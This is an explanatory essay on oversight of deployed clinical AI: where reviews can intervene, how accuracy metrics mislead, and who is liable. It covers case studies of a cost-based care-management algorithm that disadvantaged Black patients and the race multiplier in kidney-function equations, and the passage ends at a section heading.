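# Oversight points and external review in deployed clinical AI systems

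## Where oversight can enter a clinical AI system, and who answers for it

A clinical AI system is software used in routine care to turn patient data into a score, finding, recommendation or action, together with the workflow around it. Such systems may mark suspicious areas on X-rays, estimate how likely a patient on a ward is to get worse, or suggest a treatment. Fixed equations and hand-built scores, which doctors used long before machine learning, also count because clinicians rely on their output in much the same way.

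Hospitals have always checked their staff's work, but software tends to fail differently. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, note that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, in which the reader misses something subtle or stops searching after finding one abnormality. Software searches the whole image every time, but it can learn a pattern that held only in its training data, such as a link between cancer and the ink marks surgeons draw on skin near a suspected cancer. A dermatologist would never diagnose from the ink, so might not think to check whether the software does. A flaw in a widely sold model also reaches patients at every hospital that runs it.

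People can catch such flaws in many places. An oversight point is a place in the pipeline where someone can inspect a part of the system, or one of its outputs, and can change or stop it. The system's components are the parts that people can examine and change separately, such as the model or the alert threshold.

### One alert from design to withdrawal

Suppose a company builds a typical deterioration alert for hospital wards. Every hour, the software reads each patient's record and calculates a score from 0 to 100. When the score passes a set value, a nurse gets a message, checks on the patient and, if worried, calls a critical care team to the bedside.

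The designers begin by choosing the target label, the quantity the model learns to predict. Hospital records have no field called "deterioration", so they need a stand-in. Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours is convenient, but transfers depend on free beds as well as on illness, so a model trained on them would partly predict the supply of beds. Death avoids this problem, but it is rarer and includes patients who were expected to die and had chosen comfort care. Every later step depends on this choice, yet few people outside the company examine it.

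The next oversight point is the input data. Doctors order some blood tests only when they already suspect trouble, so a model that uses the presence of a test may simply reflect that suspicion. Inputs also shift without warning when a laboratory changes its equipment or night staff record vital signs less often.

Reviewers can also test the model itself through external validation, which measures its accuracy on patients and sites not used in building it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* recounts an example of why this matters, given by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan. An algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays did well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment.

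Someone must also choose the threshold score at which the message goes out and design the workflow that follows. The workflow can matter as much as the model. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) cites Madeleine Clare Elish's research on Sepsis Watch, an early-warning tool for sepsis. Elish found that the tool's efficacy relied heavily on nurses whose job was to press care teams to respond to it.

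Once the alert is live, the bedside nurse can accept or dismiss each output. Outside the ward, others may monitor the alert's performance over months or have the authority to suspend it. Liu and colleagues suggest setting hard stops in advance for high-risk situations, which saves staff from arguing about the criteria while patients are at risk. Suspending the alert also removes its correct warnings, which staff may have come to depend on.

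| Oversight point | Who can act | With what power |
|---|---|---|
| Target label | Developer; regulator, if the law treats the software as a medical device | Developer can retrain the model on another label; regulator can withhold permission to sell |
| Input data | Developer; hospital IT and laboratory staff | Developer can drop or replace a variable; hospital can repair a faulty data feed |
| Model | Developer; regulator; hospital as buyer | Developer can rebuild it; regulator can demand evidence; hospital can refuse to buy |
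| Threshold | Hospital committee, often with the developer | Raise or lower it, unless the contract or the regulator's clearance fixes it |
| Workflow | Hospital managers and clinical leads; professional bodies; accreditors | Managers can reassign alerts or add staff; professional bodies can change guidance; accreditors can make accreditation depend on a safeguard |
| Single output | Nurse or doctor | Follow it or override it, for one patient |
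| Monitoring | Hospital safety staff; developer; regulator | Investigate a change in performance, recalibrate the model, demand reports |
| Suspension | Hospital leadership; developer; regulator; court | Hospital can switch it off on site; developer can withdraw it everywhere; regulator or court can order a halt within its legal powers |

The table does not list independent researchers, journalists or patients. They can examine a component if they get the data, and they can publish what they find, but someone listed in the table has to act on it. The regulator may also lack the authority to act. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) points out that some clinical decision support falls outside the remit of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

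### What the accuracy figures measure

Most reviews of a model report a few figures, and a reader who confuses them can easily think an alert is much better or worse than it is. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 ward patients, 50 deteriorate.

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the alert fires. At 60% sensitivity, it fires for 30 of the 50 deteriorating patients and misses 20. Specificity is the share of stable patients for whom it stays silent. At 90% specificity, it fires wrongly for 95 of the 950 stable patients. The nurses therefore receive 125 alerts. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, is 30/125, or 24%.

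In general, with prevalence meaning the share of patients who deteriorate:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Because PPV depends on prevalence, the same model can perform quite differently on another ward. If only 20 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the alert fires correctly for 12 and wrongly for 98, and the PPV falls to 11% although sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. The threshold also matters. If a committee on the original ward lowers it so that sensitivity rises to 80% and specificity falls to 80%, the alert catches 40 of the 50 patients, ten more than before, but nurses get 190 false alerts instead of 95. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many nurses there are and how much work each check takes, which accuracy figures don't include.

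The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a model's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 50 deteriorating and 950 stable patients there are 47,500 possible pairs, and an AUROC of 0.80 means the model ranks 38,000 of them correctly. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, it does not detect some serious faults. If a software update added ten points to every patient's score, the AUROC would stay the same while the number of alerts jumped.

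These are all averages, and Liu and colleagues warn that an acceptable average can hide poor performance in a subset of patients, a problem known as hidden stratification.

### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues propose a medical algorithmic audit to find such faults before they do damage. They adapt it from Raji and colleagues' general method for auditing AI, which consists of scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection.

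For the ward alert, scoping would mean writing down the intended use (which patients, which wards, what the nurse should do), the intended impact and the harms that might follow. The auditor then maps the components that could contribute to an error and collects the documents on each. At this stage the auditor uses failure modes and effects analysis, a method from engineering, to list the ways each part could fail, work out the consequences and decide which risks to tackle first. Liu and colleagues distinguish an algorithmic error, which may happen once, from a failure mode, which is a tendency to malfunction under particular conditions. One missed patient is an error, but regularly missing patients whose blood results arrive late is a failure mode. They also count a correct output as an error when a plainly flawed process produced it, because the model will probably go wrong later.

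Auditors can look through the system's mistakes for a pattern (exploratory error analysis), test its performance on subgroups, or try to provoke failures (adversarial testing). Developers who audit the system can modify it in response to what they find. Users cannot, but they can control when and where it is used, for instance by keeping the alert off a ward where laboratory results are slow. Liu and colleagues therefore want developers and users to share responsibility for auditing and safety monitoring, and to give each other feedback.

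The failure analysis is meant to guide the auditor's thinking. It does not certify a system as acceptable or guarantee that the auditor has foreseen every risk. The method was also designed for internal use, and a developer may carry it out alone. That would fall short of external review, which means examination by people who did not build the component and do not profit from it.

### Human and societal oversight

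*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight broadly, as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. The paper divides oversight into at least three layers, which it illustrates with an example from radiology. A radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting an AI-written report for one patient. A system designer provides systemic oversight by watching for declining performance across many scans and retraining the model. A compliance officer provides compliance oversight by using patient reports to mandate retraining.

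People do the work in every layer of oversight, so calling all of it "human" hides a difference that matters for patients. Here, human oversight means checking by a named person who works with the system, usually one patient or one output at a time. Societal oversight means checking by regulators, professional bodies, accreditors, courts, independent researchers or the press on behalf of the people affected, usually of a component that serves many patients.

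A nurse can respond to an alert within minutes, whereas a regulator or research team may need months or years. The nurse also knows things that never enter the record, such as how the patient looks compared with this morning. But the nurse doesn't see the overall results, and a few false alerts aren't enough to tell a broken alert from a normal one. With a PPV of 24%, and treating the alerts as independent, three alerts in a row will all be false 44% of the time (0.76³) even when the system is working as designed. Someone with 10,000 records can easily tell the difference, but won't know how any particular patient looked.

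People who oversee a clinical AI system differ in how much they can change and how many patients the change affects. A nurse can override an alert completely, but only for one patient, and the model stays the same for the next. A regulator with legal authority over the product can require a change at every hospital that uses it. A mistaken change would also affect every hospital, which is one reason to accept some slowness from regulators. Researchers and journalists can also look across many hospitals, but they cannot require changes, so they depend on persuasion or embarrassment.

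Hospital committees sit between the two. They review a component, as a regulator does, but only for their own patients. They can see local data, talk to the nurses, and change the alert's threshold or switch it off within days, but they normally can't retrain a purchased model. They are also not clearly external, because their members work for the institution that bought the system and may be counting on it to save money. The title *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* distinguishes a hospital's consent to a tool from the consent of the public it treats.

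Committees also vary enormously. Price notes that local governance takes expertise, infrastructure and staff that many small or underfunded hospitals lack, so they rely on their clinicians instead. If every hospital had to validate every tool, large teaching hospitals would probably review them carefully, while others would just complete the paperwork. Fixed triggers for audits might help somewhat, though someone would still have to pay the auditors. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the main national association of US physicians, plans to press for audits of AI-driven clinical review tools every year and after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines.

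### Who answers when a check fails

If one of the 20 patients the alert misses dies, the law offers several ways to seek redress, each against a different party.

Clinicians face malpractice claims, in which the patient's family broadly has to show that the nurse or doctor fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused the harm. Licensing boards can separately discipline clinicians, including by revoking their licences. Hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence and for their own institutional failures, such as sending alerts to a phone that nobody carries. Developers face product liability when a design defect or missing warning injures someone. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) explains that medical technology companies that build AI into their devices count as manufacturers under the European Union's product liability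 directive. US law is less settled on how far product liability applies to software.

Regulators are accountable under the statutes that define their duties. Courts can review whether an agency stayed within its powers and followed proper procedure. They tend to defer to the agency on scientific judgement, however, and patients usually struggle to win damages from an agency for clearing a poor product. Researchers and the press have almost no formal duty to oversee these systems, so nobody can sue a university for failing to investigate an alert. They also have no right to the data and no power to compel a change.

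In practice the routes to liability overlap, because the developer's label, the hospital's threshold and the nurse's judgement can together cause harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey of its European region, released in November 2025, in which only four countries reported liability standards for errors by AI systems. The article proposes its own division of responsibility. Developers would answer for design, data, performance claims and disclosure of updates; health systems for procurement, local validation and training; and clinicians for appropriate use and for checking in proportion to risk. It adds that nobody can establish causation without knowing which version of the model ran and what it produced. The EU's AI Act requires deploying organisations to keep automatic logs for at least six months, according to Cognizant, but patients often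 sue later than that.

On 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) released a non-binding framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out clinical functions with some independence. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, reports that it would assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or mitigate harm. An AMA issue brief on liability, released at the end of the month, splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief targets vendors' indemnification clauses, contract terms under which one party agrees to cover another's losses. Under such a clause, a developer that loses in court can still recover its losses from the hospital.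 According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the brief mainly argues that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control.

NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates, its policy-making body, adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. Under the policy, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor would be liable for a defective clinical AI product.

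The AMA represents physicians, and all of these positions would move liability away from them. The October principle seems sound anyway. In the ward example, it makes the company responsible for the choice of label, the hospital for the choice of threshold, and the nurse only for what a nurse can know. The November protection is harder to assess. Doctors who fear a lawsuit every time they override a false alert will override too few, and the protection would remove that pressure. But if a law gave it without conditions, it would also protect a doctor who carelessly dismissed a correct alert. That patient's family might then have nobody to sue, because the product worked.

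### The dispute over the human in the loop

"Human in the loop" means that a person reviews a system's output before it takes effect. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend some version of this for clinical AI, and argues that the practice shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. His example is a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she could be held responsible if the tool turns out to be right.

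Hardly anyone in this dispute defends oversight that exists in name only. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen on what real oversight would need. The clinician must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge its recommendations and be able in practice to intervene. All four conditions must be met at once. For example, a nurse who knows that an alert is unreliable after surgery will not use that knowledge while caring for eleven other patients.

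Meeting these conditions takes a lot of nursing time. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the 125 alerts in the ward example require almost 21 hours, about 16 of them spent on stable patients. The checks also miss the worst failures, because even perfect review of every alert would not identify the 20 deteriorating patients who triggered none. Reviewing individual outputs can catch false alarms, but a missed patient will be found only if staff notice the deterioration independently or somebody later compares the alerts with what happened on the ward.

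Price concludes that health care should rely less on clinicians as overseers. He argues that most clinicians lack the expertise or time to evaluate AI, and that training will not fully eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information contradicts it. In the near term, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants developers to test their systems as independent tools that need minimal clinician oversight and could work where medical expertise is scarce, while experts audit random samples of the output. His case is particularly strong for clinics that have no specialist to oversee the AI. But it depends on good central testing, and Price himself describes gaps in how regulators and hospitals now test these systems. Removing the clinician's check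 before those gaps close could leave patients less protected than they are today.

In a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues share much of the diagnosis but draw a more political conclusion. In the abstract, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) reproduces in *Who's really in the loop?*, they argue that oversight by clinicians is largely symbolic, and that a single reviewer presumed to be neutral will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. They want AI to be one input among several in clinical deliberation, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They also propose community-owned governance with the authority to suspend harmful systems, which would give affected people a power that the table above assigns to hospitals, companies and the state. Any such body would have to settle early who sits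 on it, how it gets data from an unwilling hospital, and how it weighs the patients harmed by an alert against those it helps.

There are still good reasons to keep clinicians responsible. They can adjust for facts about a patient that the system never receives. Becker's Hospital Review argues that having a human make the final decision also prevents silent failures and leaves a record of who decided what. The arithmetic above casts doubt on the first claim, but the second holds. A patient who disagrees with a recommendation also needs a person who can explain it and has the authority to change it. European data protection law recognises a similar need. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, people subject to a fully automated decision using their health data have a right to human intervention, although the rule doesn't apply if a human is involved earlier in the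 process. In a joint framework described in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society say physicians remain ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect a patient's goals and circumstances.

That article also reports a direct challenge to the premise, published in *JAMA* in 2026. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, the investor Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who heads a health AI company, argued that in cognitive tasks AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. The Khoslas have a financial interest in that being true, which is a reason to seek independent evidence. If the claim holds for a given task, a clinician's override would on average make care worse, and the case for keeping a human involved would have to rest on accountability and consent.

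Much of the disagreement depends on how often clinicians catch a system's errors and how often they "correct" an output that was right, both of which experiments can measure. These rates probably vary by task. Clinicians can spot a false deterioration alert fairly easily, because the patient is sitting up and talking. A wrong estimate of five-year risk is harder to spot, because a doctor has nothing at the bedside to compare it with. This suggests putting clinicians in charge of outputs they can test against the patient, and leaving labels, models and long-range predictions to people with data on thousands of cases.

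### From a review to a patient outcome

None of this shows that oversight makes patients healthier. For a review to do that, five steps have to happen, each leading to the next: someone reviews a component, the review produces a finding, the component changes, care changes, and patient outcomes improve. A patient outcome here means something that happens to the patient, such as death, a transplant or a cancer found late, and doesn't include model accuracy or speed of care. Any case of oversight can be tested against these five steps.

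The review may never happen, because nobody has both the data and a reason to look. If it does happen, reviewers may find nothing or reach the wrong conclusion, for instance if they check overall accuracy when the fault lies in one group of patients. Even a correct finding may change nothing, because the reviewers often cannot alter the component, and those who can may dispute the finding or consider the repair too costly. Repairing the component may not change care if nurses learned to ignore the old alert and also ignore the new one. A change in care may not help anyone if doctors had already noticed the patients in question or had no effective treatment to give them sooner.

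Invented but plausible numbers show how few alerts might prevent a death. Suppose staff in the ward example had already recognised 18 of the 30 correctly flagged patients as deteriorating. Suppose also that a team reaches 6 of the other 12 in time to treat them earlier, and that this saves one life. The ward has then handled 125 alerts to prevent one death. If an external review led the company to raise the model's sensitivity from 60% to 70%, the number of deaths prevented would rise to about 1.2 at the same rates. If the hospital instead left the model alone and got a team to all 12 patients in time, it would rise to 2.

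McCradden and colleagues compare models with drugs. A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients, and a model likewise needs a set of surrounding practices, which they call an intervention ensemble. They cite reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials failed to beat standard care. Their example is IDx-DR, an FDA-approved system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs. Its trial set targets of 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity. At the time, the reported sensitivity of ophthalmologists under similar conditions was between 33% and 73%. The trial did not test whether patients kept more of their sight or reached a specialist sooner, so any such benefit remained a hypothesis.

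The last step is also the hardest to measure. If 10 of every 1,000 ward patients die without the alert and 9 die with it, a trial would need roughly 150,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few hospitals could run such a trial alone, and most reviews of an alert will be able to measure only whether care changed, not whether fewer patients died.

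## The care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A model trained on a badly chosen target label can pass every later accuracy check. A well-known example comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, in which US health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets a place. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

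The paper does not name the product. Government Technology identifies it as Impact Pro, and MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) names the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers use tools of this kind on roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

### The audit

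The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The health system treats that prediction as a measure of need. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolment and gave the doctors some background from the patients' records and claims.

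Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital to study 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target label, along with the patients' later health records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get. They could therefore compare the scores with both spending and illness, which they measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

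At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that the gap in blood sugar control alone would imply a 30% difference in mortality.

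The researchers then simulated a selection process without this gap by repeatedly replacing a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the gap was, but a repaired algorithm would probably not achieve it, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year in question, which a real model would have to predict.

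### How predicting cost produces bias

Suppose two patients, Anna and Beth, have the same four chronic illnesses, equally severe. Anna lives near her clinic, has paid leave and sees specialists regularly. Her care costs $3,000 a year per illness, or $12,000 in total. Beth takes two buses to the clinic and loses wages when she goes, so she skips appointments. Her care costs $2,000 a year per illness, or $8,000 in total. The programme accepts anyone whose predicted spending is at least $12,000 a year.

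The model learns from past records that people with claims like Anna's go on to cost about $12,000, and people with claims like Beth's about $8,000. It correctly predicts those amounts for Anna and Beth, so Anna gets a nurse and Beth does not. Beth would need six illnesses to reach the cut-off, so among patients who just qualify, those like Beth are 50% sicker than those like Anna.

In general, let H be the number of illnesses, a the yearly spending per illness, and C the total:

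C = a × H

If cost is a times illness H, a patient reaches a cut-off of c when H = c/a. A group with a lower a because it gets less care must therefore be sicker to qualify. This happens even if the model predicts cost perfectly, so more accurate cost predictions would not help. It also happens when race is not an input, because the claims already reflect how much care each patient gets. Removing race from the formula, as was done for kidney function equations, would therefore have changed nothing here.

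Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average. The difference was still $1,144 when they compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest that the gap may arise because insured people can still lack transport, childcare or time off work, and because Black patients may also face discrimination or have less trust in the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White primary care provider. Those who saw a Black provider took up more of the recommended preventive care.

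The scores showed almost no bias when tested against cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. Anyone who checked the model only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have passed it. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Its evaluation came from outside the company, but it could not have found the problem because it used the same label.

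### What doctors could see

A doctor who sees only the score has even less information. If Beth's score puts her at the 60th percentile, it looks plausible and is correct as a prediction of cost. The fault appears only when someone compares the health of many patients with the same score by race, using a measure other than cost. The hospital also did not ask doctors to consider patients below the 55th percentile, so doctors may never have discussed some people whose scores understated their illness.

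Doctors at the hospital had more information than the score, but it made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled, which was 19.2%. Random enrolment within each score band would have produced 18.3%, while picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have produced 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but they report a P value of 0.83 for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%, so it could easily be due to chance. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these figures are only a rough measure of doctors' judgement.

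According to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer later said nobody had caught the problem, including the manufacturer, the hospitals that bought the algorithm, and the doctors and patients.

### Changing the label

The researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. They then looked at the patients each model scored at or above the 97th percentile, using records they had kept out of training.

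| Target label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. However, that group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, which matters if the programme is meant to save money.

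After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

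The original audit was an external review. The researchers report that they had no contact with the developer until it was complete, took no money from the company and signed no confidentiality agreement. They later worked with the developer, unpaid, on the relabelling, so the 84% figure is less independent than the audit's finding.

That figure also describes scores and doesn't measure whether anyone got better care. The paper describes deploying the improved version as a goal for a future round of development. It does not show that any hospital had adopted that version, that more Black patients had enrolled as a result, or that their health had improved. A later article, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, credits the researchers with a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate, but that claim is also about prediction.

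Better selection would not necessarily make patients healthier, either. The researchers used blood pressure and blood sugar to measure need, so they first had to check that the programme itself was not changing them much within the year. Their tests ruled out a large effect. Enrolment might still prevent hospital stays, or help over a longer period. A health system could test this by randomly assigning clinics to the old or the new label and comparing hospital admissions and deaths among all their high-need patients.

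### Objections to the audit and the new label

The audit relied on data from one hospital. *AI health literacy* says the auditors acknowledged this limit, but their paper describes the algorithm as typical of the industry. The developer's national replication answers the objection well, particularly since the company had reason to want a different result. Still, the figures on enrolment and doctors' decisions come from a single health system.

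I think access is the more serious problem.

Another team could repeat this audit on a competitor's product only if a hospital or the developer agreed to share the data. Obermeyer and colleagues published their code with a synthetic dataset, and their funder, NIHCM, reports that they offered free help to remove bias from other health care algorithms. The amount of data needed may be less of an obstacle. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes AEquity, a method for detecting a biased label. Its developers tested it on the same cost problem with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

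Choosing a better label is also a value judgement. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, because the programme exists partly to reduce spending. Counting chronic conditions instead can give a mild illness the same weight as a severe one, and it misses undiagnosed illnesses. People with poor access to care probably have more of these, so the new label may retain some of the old bias. Neither label measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain the most, which may not be true. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits this case to examine how the choice of inputs also affects which patients are selected.

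None of this justifies keeping the cost label. Choosing that label was also a value judgement, and the developer made it for every hospital that bought the product. If developers published comparisons like the table above, hospitals could at least see which patients they were choosing to help.

### Official responses and their force in 2026

New York's financial services superintendent, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, responded almost immediately, writing to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes their demand that the company show the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They called the discriminatory results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum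 algorithm for racial bias*. The letter opened an investigation but did not itself order the company to withdraw the product.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to the buyers instead. On 31 August 2022 he asked the chief executives of 30 hospitals how they identified and addressed racial disparities in their algorithms. The California Hospital Association describes the request as the first step in an inquiry. Mintz's *California Attorney General Probes Bias in Health Care Algorithms* (2022) says hospitals had until 15 October to list the tools they used for clinical decisions, population health, operations and payment. Bonta offered confidentiality in exchange for the lists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California AG seeks hospital cooperation in racial bias probe*. This may have encouraged hospitals to answer, but it kept the lists from patients and researchers.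 The reports on New York and California cover only the opening stages, so they do not establish that either inquiry changed an algorithm. Any continuing legal force comes from the state discrimination laws on which the letters were based.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) went further in May 2024 with a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. One provision, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these include software and paper flowcharts, and may make recommendations about care and disease management. The rule applies to any provider that receives Medicare payments, according to DLA Piper (2024).

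The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits discrimination through such tools. It also requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

The duty to identify tools by their inputs is poorly suited to catching a biased label. A hospital that searched its tools for race as an input would miss the audited algorithm. The duty arguably still covers the algorithm because it uses age and sex, but a hospital could list it for those inputs without checking what it predicts. DLA Piper notes that the rule did not directly address implicit bias. The general prohibition applies regardless of a tool's inputs, but a hospital would need an audit like this one to know that it had a problem.

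Providers had to comply with the duties to identify tools and reduce risk by 1 May 2025. The American College of Radiology reported that by then HHS had removed several online compliance resources and undergone a major reorganisation, which made its enforcement plans less clear. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. A June HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include section 92.210, and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. It mentions no enforcement action under 92.210.

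A separate policy change may weaken the rule in practice. In April 2025 an executive order, quoted in the Federal Register (2025), made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. A practice has a disparate impact if its effect is discriminatory, whether or not anyone intended it. In July 2026 HHS (2026) announced a final rule ending such liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, the change took effect immediately, without a public comment period.

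HHS describes the July rule as a change to its Title VI regulations, whereas 92.210 implements Section 1557. It is unclear whether HHS would still treat an unintended racial gap as a violation of 92.210. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the bias they found as inadvertent. If HHS required proof of intent, a hospital could probably keep using a cost label like this one without violating 92.210.

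## The race term in kidney function equations

Unlike the care-management algorithm, the equations that US laboratories used to estimate kidney function included a race variable for more than twenty years, and it raised the estimate for every Black patient. These are fixed equations with published coefficients rather than learned models, so anyone can work out the result with a calculator. The case matters for the oversight of clinical AI because researchers have traced it from outside criticism to a patient outcome, the rate at which Black patients receive kidney transplants.

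### How the multiplier delayed patients

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in millilitres, scaled to a standard body size. To measure it, a hospital has to inject a substance such as iohexol and track how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories therefore usually calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. Creatinine also varies with muscle mass, diet and some medicines, so two people with equally healthy kidneys can have different levels (Shrestha, Haq and colleagues, 2024, *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*).

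Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace the race term to the 1999 MDRD equation, named after the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease study. Its developers justified the term by saying that Black people have more muscle on average, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception. Some of the studies behind it included few Black patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Later equations kept a smaller race term. It added 21% to the estimate of kidney function in MDRD, 16% in the 2009 equation from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), and 8% in a 2012 version that also used cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle.

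The exact multiplier in the 2009 equation was 1.159. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 mg/dL, the equation is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age) × 1.159 (if Black)

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69 mg/dL has an eGFR of 18 without the race multiplier and about 20.9 (18 × 1.159) with it.

The difference matters because, under US transplant rules, candidates start to earn waiting time when their eGFR is 20 or lower, or when they begin regular dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. More waiting time gives a candidate higher priority for a kidney from a deceased donor. A White man on the list with an eGFR of 18 is earning time, but a Black man of the same age with the same blood test result is not, because his eGFR is 20.9.

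He qualifies only when the figure without the multiplier falls to 20/1.159, or 17.3. If his kidney function drops by 1.5 a year, the fall from 20 to 17.3 takes another 1.8 years, close to the median delay of 1.9 years in a modelling study that Obayemi and colleagues cite. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years, so this delay is long, and some patients have to start dialysis in the meantime.

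### Who could force a change

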